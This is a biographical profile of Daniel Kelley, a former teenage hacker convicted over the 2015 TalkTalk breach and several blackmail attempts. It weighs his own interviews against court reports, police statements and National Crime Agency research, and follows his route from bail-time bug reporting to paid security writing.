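# Daniel Kelley: from black-hat hacker to cybersecurity researcher

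## The hacking, the blackmail and the conviction, 2011 to 2019

Daniel Kelley is a cybersecurity researcher and writer from Llanelli in south-west Wales. As a teenager he was a black-hat hacker, someone who breaks into computer systems illegally for gain, damage or amusement. In June 2019 a judge at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, sentenced him to four years' detention for 11 offences. The best known concerned TalkTalk, a British telecoms company from which hackers took the personal data of nearly 157,000 customers in October 2015. He now earns his living by writing about online crime. On his website he lists discovering WormGPT, a chatbot sold to people who wanted help with crime, among his achievements since reforming.

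Kelley's past is part of what he offers clients. In *I was led down the wrong path into cybercrime as a teenager*, a first-person feature in an advertising campaign for the retailer Co-op, Kelley and Grant Cumberbatch (2025) describe the knowledge that got Kelley into trouble as the foundation of his business. Much of the public story of his crimes comes from interviews he gave after prison, but police statements and court reports cover the same years, so readers can check his memory against them.

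Denial-of-service attacks and SQL injection recur in this section. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot get through. In a distributed attack (DDoS), many machines send the traffic at once. They often form a botnet, a group of computers infected with malicious software that lets someone else control them. SQL injection targets the database behind a website, which the site queries in a language called SQL. A carelessly built page passes whatever a visitor types to the database, so an attacker can type SQL commands and get back records that the page should never show.

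### From game cheats to the college network

Kelley gave his fullest account in 2022 to Jack Rhysider, who presents the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. It starts with the online game World of Warcraft, which he played for hours a day at a high competitive level. Opponents began knocking his team offline just before matches. He learned how on a forum for cheats. One tool looked up a player's internet address from a Skype username, and another, called a booter, flooded that address with traffic. He got both tools and used them to knock his opponents offline.

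He also learned from the forum how to find badly secured websites with search-engine queries. The first one he got into belonged to a school, and he put up a picture of a grinning troll. Then he found a flaw in a login page on a Microsoft subdomain that would have let him run his own code in a victim's browser. He reported it, and Microsoft thanked him by name on a public page. Computer Weekly's *TalkTalk hacker Daniel Kelley gives up his black hat for good* dates this to 2011. Kelley described his intent at the very beginning as "really positive" to Braue (2022), in *Life After Cybercrime, One Day At A Time*, but in the account he gave Rhysider, he vandalised the school website before he found the Microsoft flaw.

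He says he went on to report flaws to other large companies and mostly heard nothing. In 2022 he said he had reported twenty or thirty flaws and never had a negative response, but according to the Kelley and Grant Cumberbatch feature, companies often ignored or threatened him. He was left with many unfixed flaws, which he shared with people he had met on the forums. They used the flaws to break in, and he joined them.

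The evidence on when Kelley began black-hat hacking fits his account of a gradual slide better than the prosecution's account of a turning point. Tes' *Student turned to cybercrime after college rejection* (2019) reported the prosecution's claim at the Old Bailey that he turned to it when he missed the exam grades for a computing course. He missed those grades in the summer of 2013, but the court also heard that in September 2012 he had boasted on Skype of being "involved with black hat activities" and able to carry out DDoS attacks.

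The course was at Coleg Sir Gar, his local further education college, which gave him a place at a lower level instead. He attacked the college more than 40 times between September 2013 and April 2014, according to BBC News' *Daniel Kelley*, a timeline drawn from the court case. Kelley remembers "well over thirty" attacks. Prosecutors said he acted out of spite or revenge, but Kelley told Rhysider that he was an awkward teenager who dreaded the presentations on the higher-level course. He said he took the network down for an hour or two in the morning, and the college cancelled classes, which gave him an excuse to stay at home.

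The order of events favours the prosecution. Kelley says he dreaded presentations after he had finished the lower course and applied for the higher one, but BBC News reports that the attacks started in September 2013, just after the college had rejected him. It also reports that his attendance was poor, however, so he may have both resented the college and wanted to avoid it.

Kelley could not have used Mirai in the college attacks, though he said that someone online had lent him "a Mirai botnet". The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* dates Mirai's creation to the summer and autumn of 2016, more than two years after the last of those attacks. Most likely he used another botnet and later called it Mirai. The mistake doesn't affect his guilt, but it is a technical error, and technical knowledge is his main credential.

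The attacks emptied classrooms and also cut off radiologists at the local health board from diagnostic images, because the college shared a network with other public bodies. This affected the care of critically ill patients at two hospitals and created "a serious clinical risk of a catastrophic outcome", according to a statement quoted by BBC News. Security work cost nearly £400,000, and some students left the college because of the disruption to exams. Kelley says he did not know what else ran on the network.

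Kelley has since said that he regrets the blackmail but not the hacking. The college case is hard to classify this way, because he blackmailed nobody there but still put patients at risk. He gave Fearn (2022) a broader account in *I went to prison for the £77m TalkTalk hacking*, saying that he regretted everything "where there were direct victims".

### Blackmail, before and after the first arrest

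On 2 July 2015 officers from Tarian, the regional organised crime unit for southern Wales, arrested Kelley over the college attacks, seized his devices and released him on bail. Kelley told Rhysider that until then he had mostly been hacking for fun. Losing his devices "stripped my existence", he said, so he got a new computer, logged back in to his old communities and, over about three months, moved from low-level offending to blackmail and fraud.

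The dates do not fit Kelley's version of events. BBC News puts his attempt to extort 15 bitcoins from RC Hobbies, an Australian firm that makes remote-controlled cars, in March and April 2015. By May, a second Australian company, For The Record, which supplies recording systems for courts, was dealing with his demands. Fire Safety Matters' *Man jailed for cyber crimes* (2019) carried a statement that police found evidence of the Australian and Canadian offences on devices they had seized, and the order of events in the statement implies that they seized these devices in July. So he was already a blackmailer when the police first came. Some press reports of the sentencing blur the order in the same way, but Kelley's version also gives him an excuse by making the blackmail a reaction to losing his computer.

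For The Record was the company that gave in to Kelley's blackmail. He threatened its vice-president and received 10.5 bitcoins, then worth £1,731. The same day he offered to list every weakness he could find in the company's systems for another 5.2 bitcoins. The company paid, but he failed to deliver the list and demanded 10.5 more, writing that he "could annihilate your business in days". The company paid again, and went to the police only after he demanded 25 bitcoins. The three payments total about £4,300, nearly all of the £4,400 that police say he obtained from his whole campaign. Kelley's own figure of about £5,000 from one Australian company is close to this, but the "£10,000 windfall" in Braue's profile is more than double the documented total.

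The vice-president also received an email with a photograph of his infant son and a threat to ruin the boy's reputation online. The Journal's *Hacker behind TalkTalk cyber attack sentenced to 4 years* attributes that email to Kelley, but BBC News reports that nobody proved he sent it, though prosecutors argued that the sender was clearly someone he knew. In Canada, Kelley and a group called Team Hans hacked into Rogers Communications and contacted an employee by phone and email, mentioning the employee's son by name. Rogers put the cost of the hack at between £400,000 and £580,000.

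While on bail Kelley contacted For The Record again. He also tried to blackmail JISC, which runs a network for British research and education, and JJ Fox, a London cigar merchant. Neither paid, and he later tried to sell JJ Fox's data. In another case he wrote to all the customers of a hacked company and demanded one bitcoin from each, as ITV News' *'Cruel and calculating' hacker jailed for four years* reported.

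### TalkTalk, October 2015

The attack on TalkTalk needed little skill. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that it was an SQL injection, a type of attack specialists had understood for more than ten years. The company's database software had a bug for which a fix had been available for over three and a half years. TalkTalk had also failed to act on two earlier SQL injection attacks, in July and September 2015.

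Kelley told Rhysider that he was by then a moderator on a hacking forum, where a user had posted the flaw and asked for help exploiting it. The post spread quickly, and he thinks well over twenty people knew about the flaw. He passed it to an associate in a chat channel. The associate copied about 100,000 records before the site went offline, then sent them to Kelley. Kelley picked out the email addresses of TalkTalk's staff and its chief executive, Dido Harding, and wrote to them demanding bitcoin in return for not releasing the data.

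Other convictions support much of this. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that a 17-year-old who hacked the site had posted details of the flaw where others could see them, and that Matthew Hanley had taken customer data, which Conner Allsopp had tried to sell for him. So details of the flaw were circulating, and Kelley was not the only person with the data.

It is less certain whether he copied any of it himself. He pleaded guilty to hacking into TalkTalk's systems to get customer data, as BBC News' *TalkTalk hacker, 19, pleads guilty at the Old Bailey* reported in December 2016. Motherboard's *Convicted TalkTalk blackmailer warns young hackers about falling into crime*, based on an online chat with him soon afterwards, says Kelley used the flaw to steal credit card information and does not mention an associate. The BBC News timeline says he got the data "either by himself or another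 source". The account involving an associate may well be true, but it also gives Kelley the smallest role, and his guilty plea counts against treating him as only a recipient of data others had stolen.

The blackmail is not in dispute. Kelley demanded 465 bitcoins, worth over £81,000 at the time according to the Metropolitan Police statement reprinted in Parikiaki's *Man convicted of cyber crime offences* (2016). Later reports value the same demand at £217,000 or £285,000 because the price of bitcoin had risen. TalkTalk did not pay. Prosecutors said he also advertised the data on a dark-web site for $1.45 million.

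Investigators found that the attackers had accessed 156,959 customer accounts, including bank details for 15,656 of them. TalkTalk lost £42m as a direct result and £35m in other costs, including the loss of 95,000 customers. The total, £77m, appears in nearly every article about Kelley. 6KBW's *Peter Ratliff Prosecutes TalkTalk Hacker*, published by the chambers of the barrister who prosecuted Kelley, attributes that sum to an attack "by multiple hackers". Interviews often omit that others were involved, and Kelley himself counted the whole TalkTalk loss as his own when he estimated the cost of his crimes for Rhysider.

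### How the police reached him

The Metropolitan Police arrested him on 24 November 2015. He was 18, although Braue's profile gives his age as 16, and the ages in his interviews tend to be a year or two too low.

Kelley thinks the police found him because he reused a bitcoin address, which works roughly like an account number for receiving payment. He sent the TalkTalk demand through Tor, which hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through a chain of other computers. At about the same time, he was extorting a smaller company using only a VPN, a commercial service that replaces the customer's address with its own but may be able to identify the customer. He gave the same bitcoin address in both demands. He thinks the police noticed the match, concluded that one person was behind both, and got his real internet address from the VPN company.

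This chain is plausible, and people do get caught through mistakes like this. But he is guessing, and he has been more open about that in some interviews than in others. He told SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* that the police never explained it to him directly but that he was "fairly confident", mainly because the officers came to arrest him for those two hacks and nothing else.

The police account is vaguer and somewhat different. According to the statement carried by Parikiaki, officers analysed the blackmail emails and then linked Kelley's online personas to his real identity. They said they learned about JJ Fox and other victims from his devices after the arrest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second extortion had led them to him. BBC News mentions an analysis of internet addresses involved in the attack, which would fit his theory. The prosecution did cite Bitcoin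 accounts, but as evidence recovered from his devices. The police and court accounts neither confirm nor rule out the reused address.

### Charges, pleas and sentence

Kelley told SecurityWeek that he was "hit with something like 30 charges". In August 2016 BBC News' *Daniel Mark Kelley of Llanelli faces cyber crime charges* reported a first set from Tarian, apparently about seven counts, over the college, the Australian and Canadian victims and money laundering. The Register's *TalkTalk hack* (2016) then reported 14 more from the London investigation, bringing the total to roughly 21. With the later blackmail charge and any changes along the way, the total could have reached the "more than two dozen" in Braue's profile, but these reports don't account for 30.

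Kelley pleaded guilty to 11 offences on 13 December 2016, and prosecutors left eight others to "lie on file", according to Pennink's (2016) report from the hearing, *Teenage Talk Talk hacker Daniel Kelley warned he faces jail*. A charge that lies on file ends in neither a conviction nor an acquittal, and prosecutors need a court's permission to revive it. The 11 offences covered the hacking of TalkTalk and the college, blackmail, encouraging others to hack, possessing and offering stolen data, and converting the proceeds of blackmail. Reports differ on whether there were five or six counts of blackmail, but the police description of TalkTalk "and four others" suggests five.

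One more blackmail charge was still due to go to trial in January 2019. Doctors found Kelley unfit to stand trial because of depression, and prosecutors asked for that count to lie on file too, according to a Daily Mail report reproduced by the blogger Dissent (2019) in *UK*. BBC News' *TalkTalk hacker Daniel Kelley's blackmail charge dropped* confirms that the 11 guilty pleas stood. Kelley says he was innocent of the extra charge, and no jury considered it. The court sentenced him for offences he had admitted more than two years earlier, not for whatever it thought he had done, as the podcast narration suggests.

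Judge Mark Dennis sentenced Kelley on 10 June 2019. He said Kelley had hacked "for his own personal gratification" regardless of the damage, and that the blackmail revealed a "cruel and calculating side to his character", according to BBC News' *TalkTalk hacker Daniel Kelley sentenced to four years*. The court heard that his victims had suffered stress and anxiety as well as harm to their businesses. Smaller firms had spent hundreds of thousands of pounds limiting the damage, while Kelley made about £4,400. His barrister asked the judge to spare him custody because of his severe depression.

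The sentence was four years in a young offenders institution, though Kelley says he began it in Belmarsh, a high-security adult prison. He also says the judge started at twelve and a half years and reduced the sentence largely because of the security flaws Kelley had reported while on bail. He served two years and was released in June 2021, though several profiles say he spent four years in prison.

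## From reporting flaws on bail to paid security work

Kelley was on bail for nearly all of the three and a half years between his arrest over TalkTalk and his sentencing. He went back to looking for security flaws in websites, but this time he reported them privately so that the owners could fix them before others found out, a practice called responsible disclosure. He also took part in bug bounties, in which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws and reward them with money or public credit.

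While on bail, Kelley reported security flaws to get a shorter sentence. He told Rhysider that any good he did in that time would count as mitigation, the reasons a defence lawyer gives a judge for leniency. So he reported flaws "pretty much every day for two years" and collected letters of thanks. Rhysider's narration makes this sound more like atonement. Kelley's explanation is easier to believe because it is less flattering, but it also means the bail work shows little about how he would behave with nothing to gain.

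Kelley says he decided never to offend again during a week or so on remand in a London prison in 2016. By his account, he then stayed away from computers for some weeks, got bored, bought one and began reporting flaws. Judging by the dates, he had probably been reporting flaws for months before he was remanded. Much of his work went through Open Bug Bounty, a non-commercial website where researchers can report flaws in any site, whether or not its owner has asked for reports. He opened his account on the site on 25 April 2016, and site owners were thanking him by May. The first charges reported in the press came in August 2016, and a court would normally remand someone only after a charge.

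His accounts of his bail conditions conflict too. He told Rhysider that he had to register his devices with the police and could not delete his browsing history or use Tor, VPNs or the programming language Python. Braue also reported the Python ban. But according to SecurityWeek, Kelley found it ironic that he had no restrictions before his trial, when he was closest to his crimes, and several after he had reformed. ITV News reported from the Old Bailey that he had been on conditional bail, so the SecurityWeek version can't be right as it stands. That version is the interviewer's paraphrase, so the mistake may not be Kelley's.

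Accounts of the money he received for reporting flaws also differ. Kelley told Rhysider that he never asked for payment and that any money companies paid him went towards compensating his victims. SecurityWeek reported that he made a living from bug bounties while awaiting trial. Both could be partly true, but the court reports mention no compensation to victims.

### Thousands of small flaws

Most of the flaws he reported were cross-site scripting (XSS). A website with this flaw puts text from a visitor into one of its pages without checking it for code, so an attacker can add a script that runs in other people's browsers as if it came from the site. The script may steal the details that keep a user logged in, or show a fake login form. Often the attacker first has to get each victim to click on a specially made link. The SQL injection at TalkTalk was more dangerous because the attackers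 didn't need to trick anyone.

Kelley says he reported over 5,000 flaws, of which about 3,000 were fixed. Open Bug Bounty's *danielmakelley Top Security Researcher of the Month* supports both figures, listing 5,904 reports and 3,048 fixes. That is about five reports a day from April 2016 until his sentence, or eight a day if he did nearly all of it in two years. Nobody investigates eight websites a day in any depth, so most of these reports must have been quick work. He also told Rhysider that the flaws were in over 5,000 companies, but the platform's total doesn't show this because it counts reports, and one website can have several.

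Owners had fixed about 52% of the flaws he reported, compared with about 81% across the whole platform in 2024. Some owners may have ignored him or fixed the flaw without anyone recording it.

On his website's *About* page, Kelley also claims 11th place among more than 25,000 researchers on Open Bug Bounty. His profile there shows a monthly award and a series of weekly ones for reports on prominent sites, but no overall rank. By 2024 the platform had nearly 47,000 researchers, so if he did hold 11th place, it was probably some years earlier.

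Open Bug Bounty's *Security Researcher Profile* has 33 notes of thanks from site owners, dated May 2016 to May 2019. Several praise him for explaining a flaw clearly enough to fix it quickly. Brandeis University wrote that his report had helped it find a server that needed retiring, and the University of Otago thanked him for what he found in an "obscure corner" of its sites. Nearly half of the notes date from the second half of 2017, and only one came after March 2018. This fits his memory of two busy years, followed by a long stretch when depression kept him in bed.

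He also gave Rhysider a PDF of more than 300 pages of letters. In the one Rhysider read out, Deutsche Bank's head of information security thanked him for reporting a cross-site scripting flaw. His list also includes GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but that letter concerned CyberChef, a free data-processing tool GCHQ publishes, not the agency's own systems. Kelley said on the podcast that there were "thousands" of such organisations, but on his website he claims only hundreds of acknowledgements and letters, which better fits the PDF.

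His website lists two CVEs as well. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws, and security teams use its number to make sure that they are all talking about the same problem. Both entries credit Kelley as the finder:

- CIRCL's *CVE-2023-1372* (2023), a copy of the entry kept by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, describes a cross-site scripting flaw in WH Testimonials, an add-on for websites that run on WordPress. An attacker needed no account to use it. One body rated it high in severity and another medium.
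- CVE Program's *CVE-2023-1374* (2023) describes a similar flaw in Solidres, a hotel-booking add-on. The attacker already had to be an administrator of the site, which makes the flaw much less useful, and the rating is medium.

Both entries date from 13 March 2023, nearly two years after he left prison, so they aren't evidence that he reported flaws while on bail. Kelley told Rhysider in 2022 that he had filed CVEs during that time, so he must have meant others, which his website doesn't list.

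### Savings against damage

Kelley put the total cost of his crimes at close to $100 million, and said his reports had "probably saved a lot more money for companies". His main example was a flaw at Virgin Media, another British telecoms company, that would have let an attacker run commands on its systems. He considered it more serious than the TalkTalk flaw and assumed an attack would have done the same harm.

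A report saves money only if it leads the owner to fix a flaw that a criminal would otherwise have found and used. The saving is what that attack would have cost. Kelley assumes the attack was certain and would have cost as much as the TalkTalk breach, one of the most expensive in British history at the time. But criminals never exploit most flaws. In January 2025, almost two years after his two CVEs were published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either.

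Kelley's 3,048 fixed flaws would have to have saved about £25,000 each to match TalkTalk's £77m alone. If criminals would have used one in a hundred of them, each of those thirty or so attacks would have had to cost about £2.5m. That is hard to believe of cross-site scripting on small websites, so his claim depends on a few serious flaws like the one at Virgin Media. Nobody knows who else had found those flaws, how soon the companies would have noticed them, or what an intruder would have done. The savings could be large or close to nothing, and no later evidence can settle it, because the attacks didn't happen. Kelley therefore can't make the claim "confidently", as he said he could.

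One of his reports was more directly linked to his crimes. According to Rhysider, Kelley came across another flaw in TalkTalk's website while on bail, checked that it still worked and told the authorities, and it was fixed soon afterwards. Coverage of his case includes no account of this from TalkTalk or the police.

### From twelve years to four

Kelley knew from late 2016 that he was unlikely to avoid custody. Silicon UK's *TalkTalk Hacker Gets Four Year Sentence* reports that Judge Paul Worsley told him then that jail was "inevitable". He was not sentenced until June 2019. Kelley says his lawyers told him five or six times that the next hearing would be the last, and at least one delay is on record, as ISPreview had reported a sentencing date of 25 February 2019.

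Kelley told Rhysider that Judge Mark Dennis read out twelve and a half years, then ten, nine and seven, and stopped at four. Kelley's barrister had pointed to his good behaviour on bail, and the letters impressed the judge. Kelley told SecurityWeek that his reform and the help he had given others did the most to shorten the sentence. He said the judge gave little weight to his autism because he had still known he was doing wrong.

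In their court coverage, ITV News and BBC News reported the barrister's plea about depression, but not a twelve-year starting point or any reports of flaws. Jersey Evening Post ran a longer version with statements from a detective and a prosecutor, who didn't mention them either. News reports of a sentencing are short and focus more on the crime than the mitigation, so the omission doesn't prove much. The judge's full remarks would settle the point, but the published coverage doesn't include them.

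Kelley's guilty plea would have reduced his sentence even without the letters, because English judges normally take up to a third off for such a plea. If he got the full third, his sentence before that discount was six years, so the other factors together would have had to halve the original twelve and a half. Those factors could have included his youth, his health and the long delay as well as the letters. The letters plausibly helped, but Kelley is the only source for how much, and he also says that he was in shock at the hearing and that his lawyers had mentioned twelve and a half years to him beforehand.

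### The serious crime prevention order

After Kelley left prison in June 2021, the probation service supervised him until 2023. He was also under a serious crime prevention order (SCPO) until 2026, a British court order that restricts what a convicted person may do after release. Breaching an SCPO is a criminal offence. Kelley told SecurityWeek that his contained 20 to 30 restrictions.

Fearn reported some of the order's restrictions in August 2022. Kelley, who called the order "prison in a different form", had to give the police the model and hardware address of every device he used, and only an authorised third party could install an operating system for him. In a phone shop he asked to sign a contract on paper because, he said, touching the shop's tablet could have put him in prison for five years. He also thought he could not buy food at a McDonald's drive-through without first registering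 its two-way radio, though no court tested that reading.

The official purpose of a serious crime prevention order is to protect the public, not to punish. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Serious Crime Prevention Orders*, there must be a real risk that the person will commit further serious crime. An order should be exceptional and not a way of adding to a sentence. Each condition needs its own justification and must be clear enough for anyone to recognise a breach. The guidance also warns against conditions that stop people from returning to their previous type of work, unless nothing else would prevent more crime.

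That warning is the strongest support for Kelley's complaint, but it fits his case awkwardly. The only work he had done before prison was finding flaws in websites, and he had used the same skills to commit his crimes. He had also already offended on bail, so a court had good reason to want to know which devices he was using. But if the wording really covered a drive-through intercom, it was too broad to meet the guidance.

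Some of his other arguments are weaker. He told Fearn that he had not broken the law for more than seven years, but his last offences were in November 2015, less than seven years earlier, and he had spent two of those years in prison. He also said that his sentence had in effect lasted more than a decade, but he was counting from the first evidence against him, when he was 12 or 13, years before he was first arrested.

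The order still limited his career. He had to turn down employers who wanted him to join red teams, which attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses, or to advise on web application security. He also gave up a plan he had made in prison for a business that would look for companies' exposed systems. He told SecurityWeek that he was banned from the technology a cybersecurity job would need, though not from cybersecurity itself. At the time he was living on state benefits and help from his family, and he worried that his skills would fade if he could only read. The two CVEs of 2023 suggest that the order allowed some practical testing.

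The order should now be over. Kelley told Computer Weekly that it took effect on his release. Such orders can last at most five years, so this one should have expired by June 2026. He could still be under restrictions, because a court can make a new order when one expires or extend an existing one if the person faces a new charge.

### Employers and clients

Kelley's first formal job in security was at Seedata.io, a London start-up that plants decoy data to detect leaks and intruders. Its chief executive, Enrico Faccioli, told SecurityWeek that he had followed Kelley's blog and hired him after a quick call. He said he chose Kelley because he had the knowledge and research skills for an unusual role and could do it remotely and within his restrictions, and that rehabilitation played no part in the decision. He also said that probation and the authorities had been "really helpful". Faccioli's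 comments support Kelley's account of the order, since they show that an employer had to work around it.

The dates and job titles below come from Stackforce's *Daniel Kelley*, a directory profile that reproduces Kelley's CV. The companies' wording comes from SecurityWeek, a testimonial on the website of Kelley's writing agency Cyberou, and two author pages (Abnormal AI's *Author Profile* and Varonis's *Daniel Kelley*).

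| Organisation | Dates | Title on his CV | The company's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedata.io | September 2022 to April 2023 | Security Researcher | Hired as senior security researcher |
| Awen | January to September 2023 | Security Consultant | – |
| Cyberou | Since May 2023 | Founder and Writer | His own agency |
| SlashNext | June 2023 to September 2025 | Senior Security Researcher | Praise for his research and "publishing-ready" writing |
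| Abnormal AI | Posts in August and September 2024 | Not on the CV | "collaborates with our team" |
| Varonis | Since September 2025 | Security Research Consultant | "works with Varonis" |

Only his work for Seedata.io was clearly ordinary employment. His CV is the only source for his work at Awen, which worked on the security of industrial systems, and the job title it gives suggests he was a consultant.

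SlashNext, which sold protection against phishing (false messages or websites that trick people into giving up money, passwords or access), appears to have been Kelley's client rather than his employer, although he had the title of senior security researcher. The testimonial came from its vice-president of marketing, and Gracker.ai's *Daniel Kelley*, another directory profile, lists SlashNext among Cyberou's clients, along with Varonis, GitGuardian, Cyera and NordPass. In the summer of 2024 Kelley was also writing for Abnormal AI, a rival in email security, which a contractor could do but an employee hardly could. Most readers of his reports on criminal AI tools would take "senior security researcher" to mean a member of SlashNext's staff.

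Varonis, a data security company, bought SlashNext in 2025 and kept Kelley on as a consultant. His Varonis page includes posts from as early as February 2025, months before the start date on his CV, so Varonis probably moved the earliest ones from SlashNext's site. The later posts, up to January 2026, mostly describe phishing kits and malicious software for sale to criminals.

Cyberou, a marketing agency, charges from $3,997 a month for technical articles and guides, usually eight to twelve posts. For another $997, a client gets "original cybercrime research built for marketing and PR", including a monthly research story and material ready for journalists. A sponsored post on Kelley's LinkedIn profile costs $2,000 and carries a disclosure. Cyberou also promises to cut any claim that would not survive a practitioner's review. That rule is sensible, but the agency applies it to its own work,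 and clients who pay for a monthly story expect one even when there is no new criminal activity to report.

Some of the coverage of Kelley's reform has a commercial link. The Co-op campaign that carried the feature by Kelley and Grant Cumberbatch also promoted Co-op's partner The Hacking Games, which runs hacking competitions. Kelley's CV lists him as a member of The Hacking Games' advisory committee from May 2024, more than a year before the feature came out.

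## What Kelley says in public about cybercrime

Kelley has told journalists, a podcaster and a writer working on an advertising campaign how he became a criminal. His website lists nine interviews and articles but no conference talks, so his public statements on the causes of cybercrime come mostly from interviews. The longest is *Daniel the Paladin* (2022), a 71-minute episode of Rhysider's podcast Darknet Diaries.

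| Date | Interviewer or outlet | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Motherboard | Online chat before a sentencing then set for 6 March |
| 8 April 2022 | Braue, for Cybercrime Magazine | Article and radio interview, ten months after prison |
| 17 May 2022 | Rhysider, for Darknet Diaries | Podcast on his whole story |
| 2022 | Computer Weekly | Interview while he was looking for work |
| 21 August 2022 | Fearn, for Euronews | Interview about his restrictions after prison |
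| Around September 2022 | SecurityWeek | Interview shortly before he joined Seedata.io |
| 30 October 2025 | Kelley and Grant Cumberbatch | Paid content on the Guardian's website for Co-op and The Hacking Games |

Each time, Kelley had something to gain from appearing reformed. In early 2017, while awaiting sentencing, he told Motherboard that he could help others find security flaws instead of spending years in prison. In 2022 he wanted a job, and in 2025 he was promoting a campaign whose partner he advised. His accounts may still be true, but his less flattering remarks, such as his statement that he doesn't regret the hacking itself, are easier to believe.

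After prison he also started a blog and a newsletter, and Fearn found that many of his LinkedIn posts got hundreds of likes. His later writing is mostly for security companies and covers criminals' methods rather than their motives. In 2024, for example, he wrote for Abnormal AI about how criminals price access to company networks and bypass two-step logins.

### How he says teenagers start

Kelley says his path into cybercrime began when rivals knocked him offline in World of Warcraft. He told Braue that he was among the game's top 20 players and played for up to 14 hours a day. He looked for an explanation on cheat forums, which criminals also used. He told SecurityWeek that "people were hacking websites and selling stolen data" there, so he saw crime before he intended to commit any. The companies then took far less interest in the flaws he found than people on the forums and in chat groups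 did, and he ended up joining those people's attacks.

He kept hacking partly for the feeling it gave him. He told Rhysider that getting into a system gave him a sense of euphoria and achievement, and that he then looked for another system to get the feeling back. In the earlier Motherboard interview, he had compared the feeling to a drug and said that it grew stronger as his skills improved.

All of this comes from his own experience, and he presents only some of it as typical. He told Motherboard that crime "becomes a norm" for people who spend their time with online criminals. In 2025 he said that talented but isolated teenagers are easily drawn into communities that make them feel valued. He also told SecurityWeek that neurodiversity, a term that covers conditions such as autism, is "extremely common" among hackers. He presents the unanswered reports mainly as his own story, although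 he has suggested that better outlets for young people's skills might have changed the outcome.

The interviews differ on why Kelley went to the forums. SecurityWeek and Computer Weekly describe him as a player who cheated, but he told Braue and Rhysider that he was a victim first. He told Rhysider that he initially used the attack only against the team that had used it on him, because he didn't want to win by cheating. Either motive could have led him to the same forum, but the second makes him look more sympathetic.

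His account of the unanswered reports has changed more. He told Braue that he had tried to report more than 100 flaws, several times the number he gave Rhysider a month later, and "got really bored with getting no response". He told Computer Weekly that the responses became "increasingly negative", but his example was of companies not replying. In 2025 he said for the first time that companies had threatened him, which shifts more of the blame onto them.

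He also said in 2025 that there were no formal bug bounty programmes when he started. But Google had been paying people who found flaws in its websites since 2010, and Facebook since 2011. Motherboard reported that Kelley had taken part in some bug bounties before he moved into criminal circles. Few companies had such schemes, so a teenager could easily have found legal work unrewarding. Being ignored by companies may explain why he stopped reporting flaws, but it does not explain why he first broke the law, because by his own account he had attacked other players and vandalised a school's website before any company ignored him.

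### How his account compares with police evidence

The best test of Kelley's account is *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), an assessment by the National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organised crime. The agency used police cases and outside research to study how people aged 10 to 21 start offending.

The agency judged online gaming to be a common way into low-level cybercrime. After someone knocks a young player offline, the player finds out how, tries the same tool and then uses it for revenge or to win. Gaming forums often share a website with hacking forums, where players learn that the same techniques work on bigger targets. Belonging and status within these groups encourage some players to commit more serious offences, especially if they feel isolated offline. The agency also thought it unlikely that criminals often exploit young people to get them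 to offend, which fits Kelley's remark in 2025 that nobody had groomed him in the traditional sense.

Other offenders' stories resemble Kelley's. La Nación's *Lucas, hacker* (2026), a story from the BBC's Spanish-language service, reported that British police think many young offenders don't set out to become criminals. Its subject, Lucas, described the satisfaction of doing something that trained professionals had worked hard to prevent.

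The match is close, but Kelley could have learned the pattern from the police. The agency described a similar route in 2017, and the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reported that many offenders had started on game-cheat websites, according to research that included a small number of interviews. Motherboard's article on its interview with Kelley early that year mentioned boredom and a small town with few chances to develop his skills, but not gaming. He may just have left it out of a short chat, and the details he later gave Rhysider about the cheating tools sound like real memories. Still, as far as the published interviews show, he first told the gaming story after the police had publicised the pattern.

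Kelley was a typical age for a suspect. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* gives 17 as the average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime cases in 2015, the year police arrested him twice. But his crimes were unusually serious. Of 67 young people the agency studied in connection with denial-of-service incidents, eight went on to more serious offences. Most low-level offenders stop after contact with the police, but Kelley went back to blackmail within months of his first arrest.

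Gaming alone is a weak predictor of who will offend. In a survey publicised by the National Crime Agency, 20% of children aged 10 to 16 did things that break the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's hacking law, compared with 25% of those who play games. These included minor offences such as buying something with card details saved on someone else's account. The vast majority of gamers never move on to cybercrime.

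The police evidence doesn't support the idea that unanswered reports push teenagers into crime. The agency instead found that many young people don't know they can use their skills in legal security work. Kelley did know, because Microsoft had thanked him publicly when he was about 13. His case suggests that telling teenagers about legal hacking isn't always enough to keep them out of crime.

His remark about neurodiversity has some support. About 17% of the people in the agency's prevention and investigation cases from 2017 to 2020 had an autism diagnosis or said they had autistic traits, while 1–2% of the general population have a diagnosis. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first also counts self-reported traits, and the agency found no conclusive link between autism and cybercrime.

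### His advice, and whether crime paid

In 2017 Kelley's advice to young hackers was "don't do it". He told Motherboard that the courts treat online crime like any other crime and that anyone who does something serious enough will get caught. He later told SecurityWeek that young people should ask themselves why they are hacking. If it was for fun, he said, they should consider whether it was worth prison, because legal hacking could probably satisfy the same motive and pay well. He advised Computer Weekly's readers to choose a job in security, find out what it requires and use the training material and help that hadn't existed ten years earlier.

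The advice to ask about motive is useful to someone who wants a technical challenge, since a bug bounty offers the same kind of puzzle with permission. It is less useful to someone who wants recognition, which Kelley had sought legally and mostly failed to get. It also would not have prevented his attacks on his college if he launched them to avoid classes, as he says, because legal hacking would not have got him out of class.

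In 2025 he told young people to be open about what they were learning and to pay attention to the intentions of the people around them. He said that anyone who says laws don't matter is a warning sign. This is probably his best advice, because the police evidence also points to the influence of online groups. But he was less categorical than in 2017. He called "Don't do it" the obvious answer and said that everything that had happened had shaped him, though he would still tell his younger self not to blackmail anyone.

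Kelley also argues that crime was a bad way to make money. He told Computer Weekly that he could have earned more legally in less time, which is almost certainly true in his case. Police put his proceeds from blackmail at about £4,400, and he told Rhysider that he made a couple of hundred pounds more by selling stolen data. At the 2015 minimum wage for people aged 18 to 20, he could have earned the £4,400 in about 23 weeks of full-time work, while his known extortion attempts stretched from March to November of that year. His writing agency now charges one client more than £4,400 for two months of its basic service.

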